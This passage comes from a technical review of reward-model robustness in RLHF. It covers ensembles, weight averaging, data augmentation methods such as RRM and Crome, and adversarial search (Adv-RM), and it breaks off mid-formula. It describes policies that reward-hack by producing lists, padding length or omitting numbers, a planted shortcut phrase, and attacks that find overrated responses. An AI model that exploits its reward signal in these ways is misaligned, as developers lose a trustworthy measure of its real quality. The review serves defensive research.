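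The two studies differ on how best to combine the scores. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum generally did worse. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the mean was the weakest rule. Reward model size and label quality may explain the difference. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the conservative rules slightly outperformed the mean for smaller models on summaries, and they suggest that variance is a bigger problem in that setting. Coste and colleagues used even smaller models, and under best-of-n sampling the mean led to over-optimisation only when they flipped labels.

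### Errors that every member shares

Even separately pretrained reward models in an ensemble shared errors, and the policies exploited them. In the dialogue task, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. In the summarising task, summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the source.

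Eisenstein and colleagues added a third task, in which the reward scored whether a summary agreed with its source. The policy learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, because these make fewer claims that could be wrong. Ensembles brought only small gains on this task, and pretraining their members separately made little difference.

The list format is the most informative case because the comparisons did not favour it, so the members must have come to favour it through similar extrapolation. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can move the policy towards responses where all the members extrapolate wrongly in the same direction.

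Suppose that each member's reward is linear in length l, and that every member gives l a positive weight even though extra length is worthless. The mean reward then rises with l without limit, and so does the minimum, only more slowly. Subtracting λ times the variance does eventually lower the reward, because the variance grows with l² while the mean grows with l. If the weights average 0.5 and λ = 0.5, the reward peaks when l equals 0.5 divided by the variance of the weights. That is l ≈ 5.6 if the weights have a standard deviation of 0.3, but l = 50 if the standard deviation is 0.1. The penalty is therefore weakest when the members are most alike, which is also when an outside check is most necessary.

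Using evaluators from different developers can add variety. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve problems, with four language models as evaluators. Three were fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, and the fourth was the model being trained. The reward was the average log-probability that the four gave to the answer "Yes" when asked about a solution.

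The ensemble's reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, and accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, rose at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The evaluators were prompted language models that had not been trained on preference pairs, and the experiment averaged their scores. It does not show whether a more conservative rule would have resisted exploitation for longer, but using models from different developers clearly did not guarantee that their errors would differ enough to prevent it.

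To find errors that the ensemble's members share, an experimenter needs an outside measure of quality, which has its own errors. Suppose the members' errors are independent with variance 1, and the experimenter estimates them by subtracting a stronger judge's score, whose noise also has variance 1. The judge's noise then appears in every member's estimated error, so these estimates have a correlation of 0.5 even though the true errors are uncorrelated. Afrin and Shihab show that the experimenter can remove this effect by estimating the members' errors separately with two judges whose own errors are independent, then taking the covariance between the two sets of estimates. They recommend judges that work differently, such as an exact checker and a language model, but such a pair is hard to find for qualities that software cannot check.

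### What the cheaper ensembles give up

Training and running k complete reward models takes a lot of compute, and pretraining each from scratch takes much more. Designs that need less compute share some or all of the ensemble members' weights. The table compares these designs with a full ensemble. One pass means running a response through a complete reward model once.

| Design | Training | Scoring each response | Diversity given up |
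|---|---|---|---|
| Separately pretrained members | k pretraining runs and k reward-model runs | k passes | None |
| Separately fine-tuned members | k reward-model runs | k passes | Differences from pretraining |
| Averaged weights | k reward-model runs | One pass | Differences from pretraining and architecture, and any disagreement between scores |
| Several heads on one backbone | One run with k heads | One pass | All differences before the last layer |
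| Low-rank adapters on one backbone | k adapter runs | k passes, with one stored backbone | Differences from pretraining, and larger changes to the weights |

### Averaging the weights

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) train several reward models and average their weights into a single model. Scoring a response therefore takes no more compute than with one reward model, although training still takes a separate run for each model.

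Averaging the weights of unrelated networks can destroy what they have learned. Suppose two networks both compute the reward c − l, where c is correctness and l is length. One has c in its first hidden unit and l in its second, with output weights 1 and −1. The other has the same units and output weights in the opposite order. In the averaged network, both hidden units contain (c + l)/2 and both output weights are 0, so every response scores 0.

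Starting from the same pretrained model largely avoids this, because fine-tuning changes the weights too little for the units to swap roles. Ramé and colleagues rely on a property called linear mode connectivity. When two models are fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, interpolating between their weights gives a model at least as accurate as the corresponding average of their accuracies. The property fails for networks trained from scratch, even when they start from the same random weights.

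Averaging helps only if the members differ, so the team varied the data order, learning rate and dropout rate, and started the members from different checkpoints of one supervised fine-tuning run. Averaging checkpoints from a single reward-model run takes less compute but worked less well.

Ramé and colleagues use a simplified model to show how averaging weights differs from averaging scores. If each training run learns a feature with probability p, the feature's influence in a large ensemble is proportional to p when scores are averaged and to p² when weights are averaged. A feature learned in 90 per cent of runs therefore counts about 20 times as much as one learned in 20 per cent when weights are averaged, compared with 4.5 times when scores are averaged. Averaging weights thus favours features that every run learns over accidents of a single run, such as memorised wrong labels. In an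 experiment with a quarter of the labels flipped, the averaged network fit the wrong labels less closely than the averaged scores did.

A shortcut that every run learns has p = 1, so it keeps its full weight. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the example of reward models that all rely on summary length.

The main test of weight averaging was summarisation with reinforcement learning, where a language model supplied the preference labels and judged the results. A policy trained with a reward model that averaged the weights of six others won 79.4 per cent of comparisons against one trained with the best single model. Averaging ten models delayed the eventual collapse in performance but did not raise its peak. Weight averaging also produced better policies than averaging the models' scores, but the score-averaging ensemble had only two members because of the compute it needed.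 The experiment therefore doesn't show how weight averaging compares with an ensemble of five or six.

Averaging the weights of several reward models produces one model with a single score, which leaves no set of scores from which to take a minimum or compute a variance penalty. Averaging also requires the models to start from the same pretrained weights, which rules out the separate pretraining that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

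### Several heads or adapters on one backbone

In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three output layers, or heads, on one shared network and use the lowest of their scores. Each extra head has only one weight for each of the shared network's features, so it adds almost no computation to scoring.

One experiment compared a reward model with three heads to a full ensemble of three models and to a single model. The proxy reward models and the policy had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold reward model had 6.7 billion. Under PPO, the policy over-optimised against the single model, but with the three-head model it reached a gold reward similar to the full ensemble's. The three-head model needed one pass through the training data, while the full ensemble needed nine, three for each member.

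This result is encouraging for such a small addition, but it comes from one dataset and one proxy size. The heads share the same features, so if the backbone represents a bad response in the same way as a good one, no head can score them differently. The heads also learn from the same pairs, so on a frozen backbone, heads trained to convergence would differ only where those pairs leave their weights undetermined. Ahmed and colleagues train the backbone as well, but the heads still share its features.

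In earlier work, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found that giving a reward model separate heads on a shared backbone improved its uncertainty estimates, but that these estimates were only weakly related to its actual errors on summaries. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that they got a better result because their questions were more open-ended.

Low-rank adapters let the ensemble's members differ inside the backbone too. An adapter leaves a pretrained weight matrix frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 8, the thin matrices have about 66,000 weights in total, compared with 16.8 million in the original. An ensemble can store one backbone and k adapters, but each adapter changes the calculation inside the network, so every response needs a separate pass for each adapter.

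*UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which adapter ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads. This is consistent with adapters being freer to produce different features. But the members of an adapter ensemble still start from the same pretrained weights, so they will tend to share any errors that come from pretraining.

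## Can added or altered preference pairs remove the shortcuts?

Added preference pairs can greatly reduce a reward model's reliance on a shortcut if they separate the shortcut from quality and are labelled correctly. Ordinary data contain few such pairs, so developers recombine existing responses, have a language model rewrite them, or pay people to check existing labels. These methods add work before policy training but not during it, because they still produce a single reward model, which, unlike a full ensemble, takes no more compute to run than a plain one.

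### Responses borrowed from other prompts

RRM matches prompts with responses written for other prompts. The method is based on a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities influence which. In this graph, the quality signal depends on the prompt and both responses, while an artefact such as length or bold type depends only on the responses. Ordinary training data cannot always separate the signal from the artefact, because every response comes with the prompt it was written for.

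Liu, Xiong and colleagues break this link between artefacts and labels by adding new preference pairs. They match the same two responses with a different prompt, which should change the label even though the artefacts are the same. They also keep a prompt and its response but compare that response with ones taken from other examples, so that the artefacts vary while the label stays fixed.

Suppose a dataset has two prompts. Prompt A is "Which planet is largest?" Its chosen response, A⁺, is "Jupiter, which is about eleven times as wide as the Earth", and its rejected response, A⁻, is "Saturn". Prompt B is "How long should I boil an egg?" Its chosen response, B⁺, is "About nine minutes for a firm yolk, or six for a soft one", and its rejected response, B⁻, is "An hour". The four responses make six pairs under prompt A.

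| Pair under prompt A | Label | Which response is longer? |
|---|---|---|
| A⁺ and A⁻ | A⁺ wins (original label) | The winner |
| A⁺ and B⁺ | A⁺ wins | About equal |
| A⁺ and B⁻ | A⁺ wins | The winner |
| A⁻ and B⁺ | A⁻ wins | The loser |
| A⁻ and B⁻ | A⁻ wins | About equal |
| B⁺ and B⁻ | Tie | B⁺ |

The same rules give six more pairs for Prompt B, which brings the total from two comparisons to twelve. The longer response wins both original comparisons. In the eight added pairs with a winner, the longer response wins twice and loses twice, and the other four pairs have responses of about equal length, so word count no longer predicts the label. The wrong answer "Saturn" beats the advice about eggs because the method assumes that a rejected response is still an acceptable attempt at its own prompt.

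The full method borrows the four responses to two other prompts, chosen at random. Each prompt then has six responses, which form 15 possible pairs. One is the original pair, eight compare one of the prompt's own responses with a borrowed one, and six are ties between borrowed responses. The method therefore adds 14 pairs to the dataset for every original pair.

Most of these are too easy to teach the model anything. Liu, Xiong and colleagues first train an ordinary reward model on their 700,000 original pairs and use it to score about 4.9 million of the new ones, a random half. They keep a pair only if the predicted probability that the first response wins is at least 0.2 away from the label, counting a tie as 0.5. They therefore drop a pair that the model gets right with a probability of 0.95, but keep a tie that it scores at 0.75. The final training set has 2.4 million pairs, including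 the originals, so about a third of the scored pairs passed the filter.

In the earlier example with only correctness and length, the tie between B⁺ and B⁻ would push the length weight to zero. A neural network could satisfy the tie in another way, by rewarding length only in responses that address the prompt. Let t be 1 for such a response and 0 for any other, and let the reward be

5t + t · (w_c · c + w_l · l).

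Borrowed responses then all score 0, which satisfies every tie, and responses to the right prompt outscore them by about 5 points or more. The original pairs still fix only the sum of w_c and w_l, so the added pairs don't narrow down the length weight. Liu, Xiong and colleagues prove that their augmentation removes the artefact's influence, but they define an artefact as something whose effect doesn't depend on the prompt. Experiments are needed to show whether real networks learn this solution.

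### What RRM changed in practice

The main experiment used a reward model built on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The model takes two responses together and predicts which one wins, so it differs slightly from a Bradley–Terry model. On RewardBench, a test of 2,985 comparisons, average accuracy rose from 80.6 to 84.2 per cent. Accuracy rose from 51.5 to 65.6 per cent on difficult chat questions but fell from 94.6 to 90.6 per cent on reasoning. Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest that such artefacts matter less in mathematics and code.

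They then used the reward models to select or train policies and compared the answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2, a set of open-ended instructions. The length-controlled win rate adjusts statistically for the judge's preference for long answers. Each cell gives the result with the ordinary reward model, then the result with RRM.

| Policy | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
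|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 36.9 → 47.7 | 50.1 → 53.2 | 3,072 → 1,770 |
| Best of 64 | 40.5 → 62.8 | 57.6 → 63.0 | 2,992 → 1,770 |
| DPO | 33.5 → 52.5 | 41.1 → 43.3 | 2,416 → 1,723 |

The answers became much shorter without losing to GPT-4 more often, which is good evidence that the reward model had stopped rewarding length. The raw win rates rose far less than the adjusted ones, so most of the improvement came from cutting useless length.

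The ties contributed little. Without them, the DPO policy's length-controlled win rate was 51.7 per cent instead of 52.5, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, was slightly higher. Most of the improvement must have come from the pairs that set a prompt's own response against a borrowed one, as one would expect if a network can satisfy ties between irrelevant responses without changing how it scores relevant ones.

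Liu, Xiong and colleagues also planted a shortcut by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses in the training data. They then put the phrase in front of randomly selected candidate answers. Best-of-n selection picked answers with the phrase less often when it used RRM than when it used the ordinary model. The main attraction of RRM is that they did not have to specify the shortcut in advance.

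### Rewriting one quality at a time

A borrowed response differs from the original in almost every respect, so the comparison mainly teaches relevance. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, introduce a method called Crome that makes finer comparisons. It has four steps:

1. A language model reads a question and its two answers and names the qualities that should decide between them, such as accuracy or clarity.
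2. The same model rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of those qualities and is told to leave the rest alone. An improved answer counts as better than the original, and a worsened one as worse.
3. Pairs of answers, including the rewritten ones, are placed under an unrelated question and labelled as ties.
4. A baseline reward model scores the new pairs, and only those on which it is uncertain or wrong stay in the training set.

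For example, a less accurate answer to the question of why the sky is blue might keep the original's style but say that the sky reflects the sea. A reward model that relies on style cannot tell the two answers apart, so it has to learn something about accuracy.

Rewriting an answer can change a shortcut feature along with its quality. A clearer answer may also be longer, and that pair alone would teach the reward model that longer is better. Labelling the same two answers a tie under an unrelated question is meant to cancel this, because they still differ in length but neither is useful. RRM uses ties for the same purpose, and here too a neural network might fit the ties and still keep the shortcut.

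Training combines the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs with a winner and the tie loss from the earlier two-feature example, and Srivastava and colleagues give the two equal weight. (The formula as printed has an extra minus sign before the tie term, which would reward large differences between tied answers.)

Other ties changed only the style, either by paraphrasing an answer or by rewriting the rejected answer to match the chosen one's content while keeping the rejected answer's style. Every version with ties did better than training on the improved and worsened answers alone. Ties between answers placed under unrelated questions gave the best average on RewardBench. The rewrites with matched content did best on reWordBench, which tests whether a reward model keeps its ranking when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. The reWordBench result suggests that reward models learn something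 from ties between relevant answers that they don't learn from ties between irrelevant ones, although a rewrite can also alter the content by accident.

The next table compares the main version with RRM and plain reward modelling. All three use the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with the Bradley–Terry loss and start from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of comparisons labelled by a language model. The figures are percentages of comparisons ranked correctly.

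| Method | Held-out UltraFeedback | RewardBench, average | RewardBench, hard chat | RewardBench, safety | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 74.6 | 79.1 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 61.5 |
| RRM | 74.8 | 83.5 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Crome | 74.0 | 85.5 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 69.8 |

Adding the pairs barely changes accuracy on held-out pairs from the original source, so a developer who tested only on that source would see no reason to add them. Crome's largest gain is on safety, and RRM remains better than Crome on hard chat questions.

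Crome's lead over RRM in best-of-n sampling grew with the number of candidates. When each reward model chose from 4 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice on 28 per cent of prompts and RRM's on 14 per cent. With 32 answers, the figures were 45 and 22 per cent. However, 32 candidates correspond to only about 2.5 nats of KL divergence, so this test is weak evidence of how Crome would perform in a reinforcement learning run of tens of nats.

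### Who checks the generator?

Crome labels each rewritten pair according to the instruction given to the rewriting model. If the model was told to worsen an answer and failed, or accidentally improved something else, the label is wrong. Srivastava and colleagues verify rewritten pairs before using them but acknowledge that imperfect rewrites can still add noise.

The filter applied next cannot serve as a second check on the labels. It keeps pairs where the baseline reward model's prediction differs from the label, which may happen because the label is wrong. RRM's filter has the same weakness, though RRM assigns labels by a simple rule, without any rewriting.

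Replacing the generator gives an indirect test of its influence. The main experiments used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced it with the smaller Gemma 3, which has 27 billion parameters, Crome still beat RRM, but its lead fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. These figures are for reward models that read both answers together. Srivastava and colleagues took the remaining lead as evidence that the method does more than pass on the generator's knowledge, but the size of the drop shows that the generator also matters a good deal.

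The theory shows that, with a perfect generator and several other assumptions, the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of shortcuts, so nobody has to list them. But the proof also requires that changing a quality never changes a shortcut. An edit that makes an answer clearer but also longer breaks this condition, and most real edits probably do too.

The extra work is several language model calls for each original pair. If one call lists five qualities, five more each make a rewrite for one quality, and another five check the rewrites, a single pair needs 11 calls and a dataset of 100,000 pairs needs 1.1 million. The filter reduces the number of training pairs but not the number of calls, because it acts on finished rewrites.

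### Choosing which ties to train on

The most direct way to counter a shortcut is to train on ties between two good answers that differ only in that shortcut. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) study how many such ties training needs. They work mainly with DPO, where the policy defines an implicit reward: β times the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy.

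Let m be the difference between the rewards of two tied responses. The slope of the tie loss with respect to m is

½ · tanh(m/2).

If the model already scores the two responses in a tie equally, the loss has a slope of zero and the pair doesn't change the model. The slope is 0.025 at a score difference of m = 0.1, 0.23 at m = 1, and 0.45 at m = 3, close to the maximum of 0.5. The same loss applies to an ordinary reward model, so it also makes sense that RRM's filter drops ties with a predicted probability between 0.3 and 0.7, where the score difference is below about 0.85.

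A tie's effect depends only partly on the strength of its push. As the tie changes the weights on the shortcuts, the original preference pairs pull the model back towards fitting those pairs, which can even make it rely more on shortcuts. Moya, Matlia and colleagues derive a formula for the net effect of adding one tie with a small weight, for a log-linear policy (a simple model with fixed features). In simulations its predictions were off by about 4 per cent and had the right sign 99.8 per cent of the time.

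That formula requires gradients and an estimate of the loss's curvature, which take a lot of computation for a language model. A simpler rule ranks the ties by the size of m and keeps the top ones, which takes less computation because it requires only the probabilities of each response. If the differences between tied responses follow a suitable normal distribution, this rule is the best on average among those that use only m.

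Moya, Matlia and colleagues tested both rules on data that reversed the shortcut's correlation with quality in training. With a small neural reward model, 500 selected ties gave higher accuracy than 1,500 random ones. They then fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on two tasks. One was a version of the hotel task from the earlier paper by Moya, Semendinger and colleagues. In the other, safe answers usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test. With 500 ties, the rule that uses fewer resources reached 92.1 per cent on the hotel task, compared with 74.6 per cent for random selection, and 68.4 per cent on the emoji task, compared with 59.3 per cent.

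Selecting ties this way requires training once without them, making a pass over the candidates, and then training again from the original starting point. This saves computation on the ties but not on the preference pairs, which are used in both runs.

Correct ties were available in these experiments because the hotel descriptions had separate fields for irrelevant facts, and deleting emojis left the safe answer's words unchanged. Moya, Matlia and colleagues leave open how to build reliable ties for natural text and how many to use. Building ties their way also requires knowing the shortcut in advance, whereas Crome requires a list of good qualities and RRM requires neither.

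Selecting for large m could do harm when some of the ties are false, meaning that one response is really better. Suppose 5 per cent of the candidates are false ties, and the model scores the two responses very differently in all of them. If it does the same for a fifth of the true ties, false ties make up about 21 per cent of the selected set. A human check would be most useful after the selection, when far fewer pairs remain.

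### More ordinary pairs, with better labels

The alternative is to improve the quality of the data without changing its form. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after checking. They trained eight reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on these pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss and no special ties or rewrites.

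The checking began with about a million pairs, built up over eight rounds. For each pair, a language model described the task, the qualities a good response should have and how to judge it. Human annotators used these notes to label part of the data, correcting the notes as needed. They had to check factual claims with a search engine and have code run to test it. They could consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves.

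The procedure then tested a reward model, trained on the current data, against the human labels and used the results to choose which pairs to label next. For each human-labelled pair, let p be the probability the model gave to the response that people chose. The procedure retrieved 8 similar unchecked pairs when p was 0.5 or less, which counted as a wrong prediction, and 8(1 − p), rounded up, when p was higher. A p of 0.6 therefore brought in 4 pairs, and a p of 0.9 brought in 1. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs, guided by similar human-labelled examples in the prompt.

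The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human involvement. Pairs whose labels agreed with the best reward model so far could be kept without relabelling, and language models judged the rest. A separate reward model trained only on human-checked pairs further filtered the data.

RM-Bench tests whether reward models use style as a shortcut. In its hard comparisons the worse response has the more attractive style, so a model that judges by style scores below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. An earlier 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 42.1 per cent on these comparisons, and the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model tested scored 54.0 per cent. The new 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1 scored 86.5 per cent. The new model of the same size based on Qwen3 scored 70.1 per cent with the same data, so the pretrained model still made a large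 difference.

Little of this is due to the number of pairs. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs gave no improvement over the model trained on the small starting set. A preliminary model trained on only about 290,000 checked pairs, 1.8 per cent of that version's data, beat the best earlier open model on average across six benchmarks. This strongly supports the earlier argument that more data of the same kind does not remove shortcuts.

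Human work made the largest difference in tests on the first round of checking. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and human checking raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points. With the notes they added 1.1, and with the notes, search engines and other tools they added 3.2, so careful verification helped more than human opinion alone.

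Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise on RewardBench from about 80 to over 90 per cent did not reliably bring gains on other benchmarks. The RewardBench gains of RRM and Crome lie largely in or near that range, so their results on reworded answers and selected responses are better evidence of robustness than their RewardBench averages.

### What the methods need and when they fail

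The table lists the work each method adds before policy training.

| Method | Added data | Added work | Reward-model or DPO runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | 1.7 million recombined pairs | Scoring 4.9 million candidate pairs | 2 |
| Crome | Rewritten answers and ties | Several language model calls per pair, verification and scoring | 2 |
| Selective Tie Learning | A few hundred ties in the experiments | Building and scoring candidate ties | 2 |
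| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 26 million checked pairs | Human verification, language model labels and retrieval | At least 10 for the first final model |

RRM assumes that anything valuable about a response depends on the prompt. If a prompt asks for a 500-word essay, length matters because of the prompt, and the reward model can still learn this from the original pairs. But a general preference for fuller explanations applies to every prompt, so RRM treats it as an artefact.

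Suppose people value each unit of correctness at 0.6 and each unit of length at 0.4, and false ties push the reward model's weights to 1 for correctness and 0 for length. Given two correct answers whose lengths differ by 2, people would choose the longer one 69 per cent of the time, but the reward model scores them equally. The reward then gives the policy no incentive to write the fuller answer. This lowers quality somewhat, but the mistake is hard to exploit because the policy cannot raise its reward by padding.

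Mistakes about safety are more serious. Liu, Xiong and colleagues note that safety matters whatever the prompt, but their rule marks a safe and an unsafe response as equal if both come from other prompts. It can also mark an unsafe response as the winner because that response fits the prompt. They suggest removing such pairs with a separate safety model. With the added pairs, safety accuracy rose in their main experiment, but in Srivastava and colleagues' tests it fell from 77.5 to 74.7 per cent for the reward model that reads both answers together.

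Crome assumes that the generator can change one quality without changing others that matter. In a detailed technical explanation, completeness and length are hard to separate, because removing a necessary step also shortens the answer. If a paraphrase shortens the answer by dropping such a step, labelling it as a tie would teach the reward model to ignore the omission.

The Skywork approach assumes that the notes given to annotators describe what people want. If the notes called for detail in every answer, careful checking could preserve a shortcut it was supposed to remove. Liu, Zeng and colleagues let annotators correct the notes but acknowledge that a fixed protocol may miss minority preferences.

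All four methods also build their pairs before the policy starts training on the reward model, so they can miss errors in responses that appear only once the policy has drifted. Finding those errors takes adversarial search or fresh labels on the policy's own outputs.

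## Can an adversary find the reward model's errors before training does?

An adversary can find many of a reward model's errors before policy training does, but something other than the reward model has to confirm that they are errors. Policy training searches for high-scoring responses, including ones the reward model overrates. Adversarial methods deliberately run such a search earlier, then use the results to correct the reward model or discount its scores. They differ mainly in how they determine that a high-scoring response is bad, usually without human labels.

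### A policy that splits two reward models

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model for this decision. In their method, Adv-RM, the reward model under attack is the target, with score r₁, and the other is the comparison model, with score r₂. Both scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A separate language model, the adversarial policy, learns by reinforcement learning to write responses that the target scores well and the comparison model scores badly. Its reward for a response y to a prompt x is

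r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y) if r₁(x, y) > T(x), and

r₁(x, y) − C otherwise.

The threshold T(x) is the average target score of an ordinary fine-tuned model's responses to the prompt x. The constant C is meant to be large enough that a response that misses the threshold always gets a lower reward than one that passes it.

Suppose λ = 10, C = 25 and T(x) = 0. A response with r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = −2 earns 20.5, while a response that both models score at 2 earns −18. A response with r₁ = −0.5 earns −25.5 whatever its r₂. Most of the reward therefore comes from lowering r₂ while keeping r₁ just high enough. (The paper's appendix gives C as −25, which would reward missing the threshold if the formula subtracted it.)

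A filter then keeps only the responses that pass the threshold and whose r₁ − λr₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. If r₁ − λr₂ is normally distributed among ordinary responses, only about one in 40 of them would be that far above the average.

Each surviving response becomes the rejected response in a new preference pair, and the chosen response is an ordinary one from the fine-tuned model with an above-average target score. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch with the Bradley–Terry loss. They then train another adversarial policy against the new reward model and repeat the process. They stopped after two rounds because the attack no longer worked.

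### How often the search succeeds

The first test used the synthetic design of Gao and colleagues, with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. The target and comparison models had 8 billion parameters each and were trained on the same pairs in different orders. By a strict definition, an attack succeeded if the target scored the response above the ordinary average while the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts, with four attempts at each.

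A policy trained directly against the target met the strict definition on only 1.3 per cent of prompts, even after three times as many steps as gave the best results. Many of its responses were still good, with quirks such as excessive formatting. So Adv-RM finds more extreme errors than ordinary policy training does. Correcting them may not remove the milder errors that a policy would exploit, so the corrected reward model has to be tested by training policies against it.

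On the training prompts, the full method had a strict success rate of 92.9 per cent. It fell to 73.3 per cent without the filter, to 16.4 per cent with equal weights on the two scores, and to zero without the threshold.

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading reward models of the time. Here an attack succeeded if the target preferred the adversarial response and a judge preferred the other response. Four people judged 50 pairs for each method. The two language model judges compared responses to 128 prompts, and their preference counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped. The table gives success rates in per cent.

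| Target reward model | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2, 27 billion | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79 | 76 | 82 |

When people judged the results, the policy trained directly against each target reward model succeeded only 18 to 24 per cent of the time. The search found a different weakness in each model, such as tolerance for missing punctuation or for random text in the middle of an answer. Attacks on one model worked weakly or not at all on the others, so adversarial pairs made for one reward model may be of little use for another.

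### More stable training, hardly better answers

Bukharin and colleagues tested the corrections by training 8-billion-parameter policies against the retrained reward models. With human preference data, these policies stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary reward model. Training was also more stable than with ensembles or with RRM, a strong baseline.

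With Adv-RM, the best gold reward reached during training rose only slightly in the synthetic setting. The method mostly postpones the decline, so a developer who could stop at exactly the right step would gain little from it, while one who cannot tell when quality has started to fall would gain more. The adversarial rounds roughly triple the computation of ordinary RLHF.

Adding about 1,000 pairs gave the best policies, and adding more made them worse. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the adversarial responses are so similar to one another that training on many of them leads to overfitting. A third round brought minimal gain.

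On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 83.3 to 84.0 per cent. This gain is about the size of the sampling error in either score, and the team had also used RewardBench to choose which checkpoints to keep. Within that average, accuracy rose from 61.2 to 64.0 per cent on difficult chat questions but fell from 97.2 to 96.1 per cent on ordinary ones. The added pairs did no visible harm, but there isn't enough evidence to conclude that they made the reward model more accurate in general.

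### When disagreement gives the wrong label

Adv-RM assumes that a response is bad if the target model scores it highly and the comparison model gives it a very low score. Bukharin and colleagues checked this by measuring the correlation between disagreement and the gold model's reward. It was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses from the adversarial policy. They conclude that disagreement is useful for finding adversarial examples but that penalising it throughout policy training may mostly add noise.

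Disagreement between two reward models is, by itself, little evidence about a response's quality. Suppose, as a simple case, that each model's score is the true quality plus an error, and that the two errors are independent with the same variance. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the quality and leaves only the errors, so the difference contains no information about quality. Any evidence that the response is bad has to come from how low the scores are.

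Let quality and both errors be normally distributed with a variance of 1, and let the chosen response have a target score of 0.5.

| Adversarial response | Difference in scores | Expected quality | Chance that it is better than the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ = 0.5, r₂ = −3 | 3.5 | −0.83 | 12% |
| r₁ = 2, r₂ = −1.5 | 3.5 | 0.17 | 46% |

The two responses have the same disagreement, but the label is fairly reliable for one and almost as likely to be wrong as right for the other. With λ = 10, the adversarial policy earns 30.5 for the response with the more reliable label and only 17 for the other. This difference is the argument for a large λ, and it is consistent with the collapse in success when the two scores had equal weights.

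Labels can still be wrong, because the comparison model, rather than the target, may be wrong. For example, the target might score a correct answer in an unusual format, such as a dialogue, at 1, while the comparison model scores it at −2. The answer passes the threshold, receives a reward of 21 and goes into the training data as a rejected response. The new reward model then learns the comparison model's mistake. Later rounds are unlikely to correct it, because the adversary searches only for overrated responses and this one is now underrated.

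In the human judgements, 17 and 21 per cent of the attacks on the two Nemotron models failed, which gives an idea of how common this is. Those failures include ties, so not all of them are good responses with a bad label, and with 50 pairs per model the figures are uncertain by about ten percentage points. Llama 405B's judgements are much harder to interpret, as it confirmed only 24 per cent of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model. Bukharin and colleagues point out that adversarial responses may fool language model judges too, and the human judgements support this. But a developer who had only Llama 405B's judgements would conclude that most of the labels were unsupported.

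Few pairs enter the training set, so checking their labels by hand would not take long. At two minutes each, 1,000 pairs would take about 33 hours. Bukharin and colleagues present the absence of human annotation as an advantage. They consider it too expensive to have annotators find the disagreements, as Dario Amodei and others proposed in 2016, but having people check only the filtered pairs would be much less work.

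Human checking cannot help with errors that both reward models share, because those never reach the checker. In the earlier example, a response that both models overrated at 2 earned −18, so training moves the adversarial policy away from such responses. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which could matter a good deal in practice, since all the members of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles came to score lists higher, even with separate pretraining. Adv-RM would not correct a shared preference like that. When its attacks stop working after two rounds, the search can no longer find disagreements, but errors may remain.

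### Taking the label from the writer

REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), needs no comparison model because it labels each response according to which policy wrote it. Responses count as good if they come from an aligned policy, trained on the preference data, and bad if they come from a misaligned policy, trained on the same data with the labels reversed. The reward model then steers both policies towards responses that it scores wrongly.

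The steering works one token at a time. The aligned policy proposes its k most likely next tokens, and the reward model scores the unfinished response with each of them added. REFORM picks the token with the lowest value of

r(x, response so far) − α · log(probability of the token),

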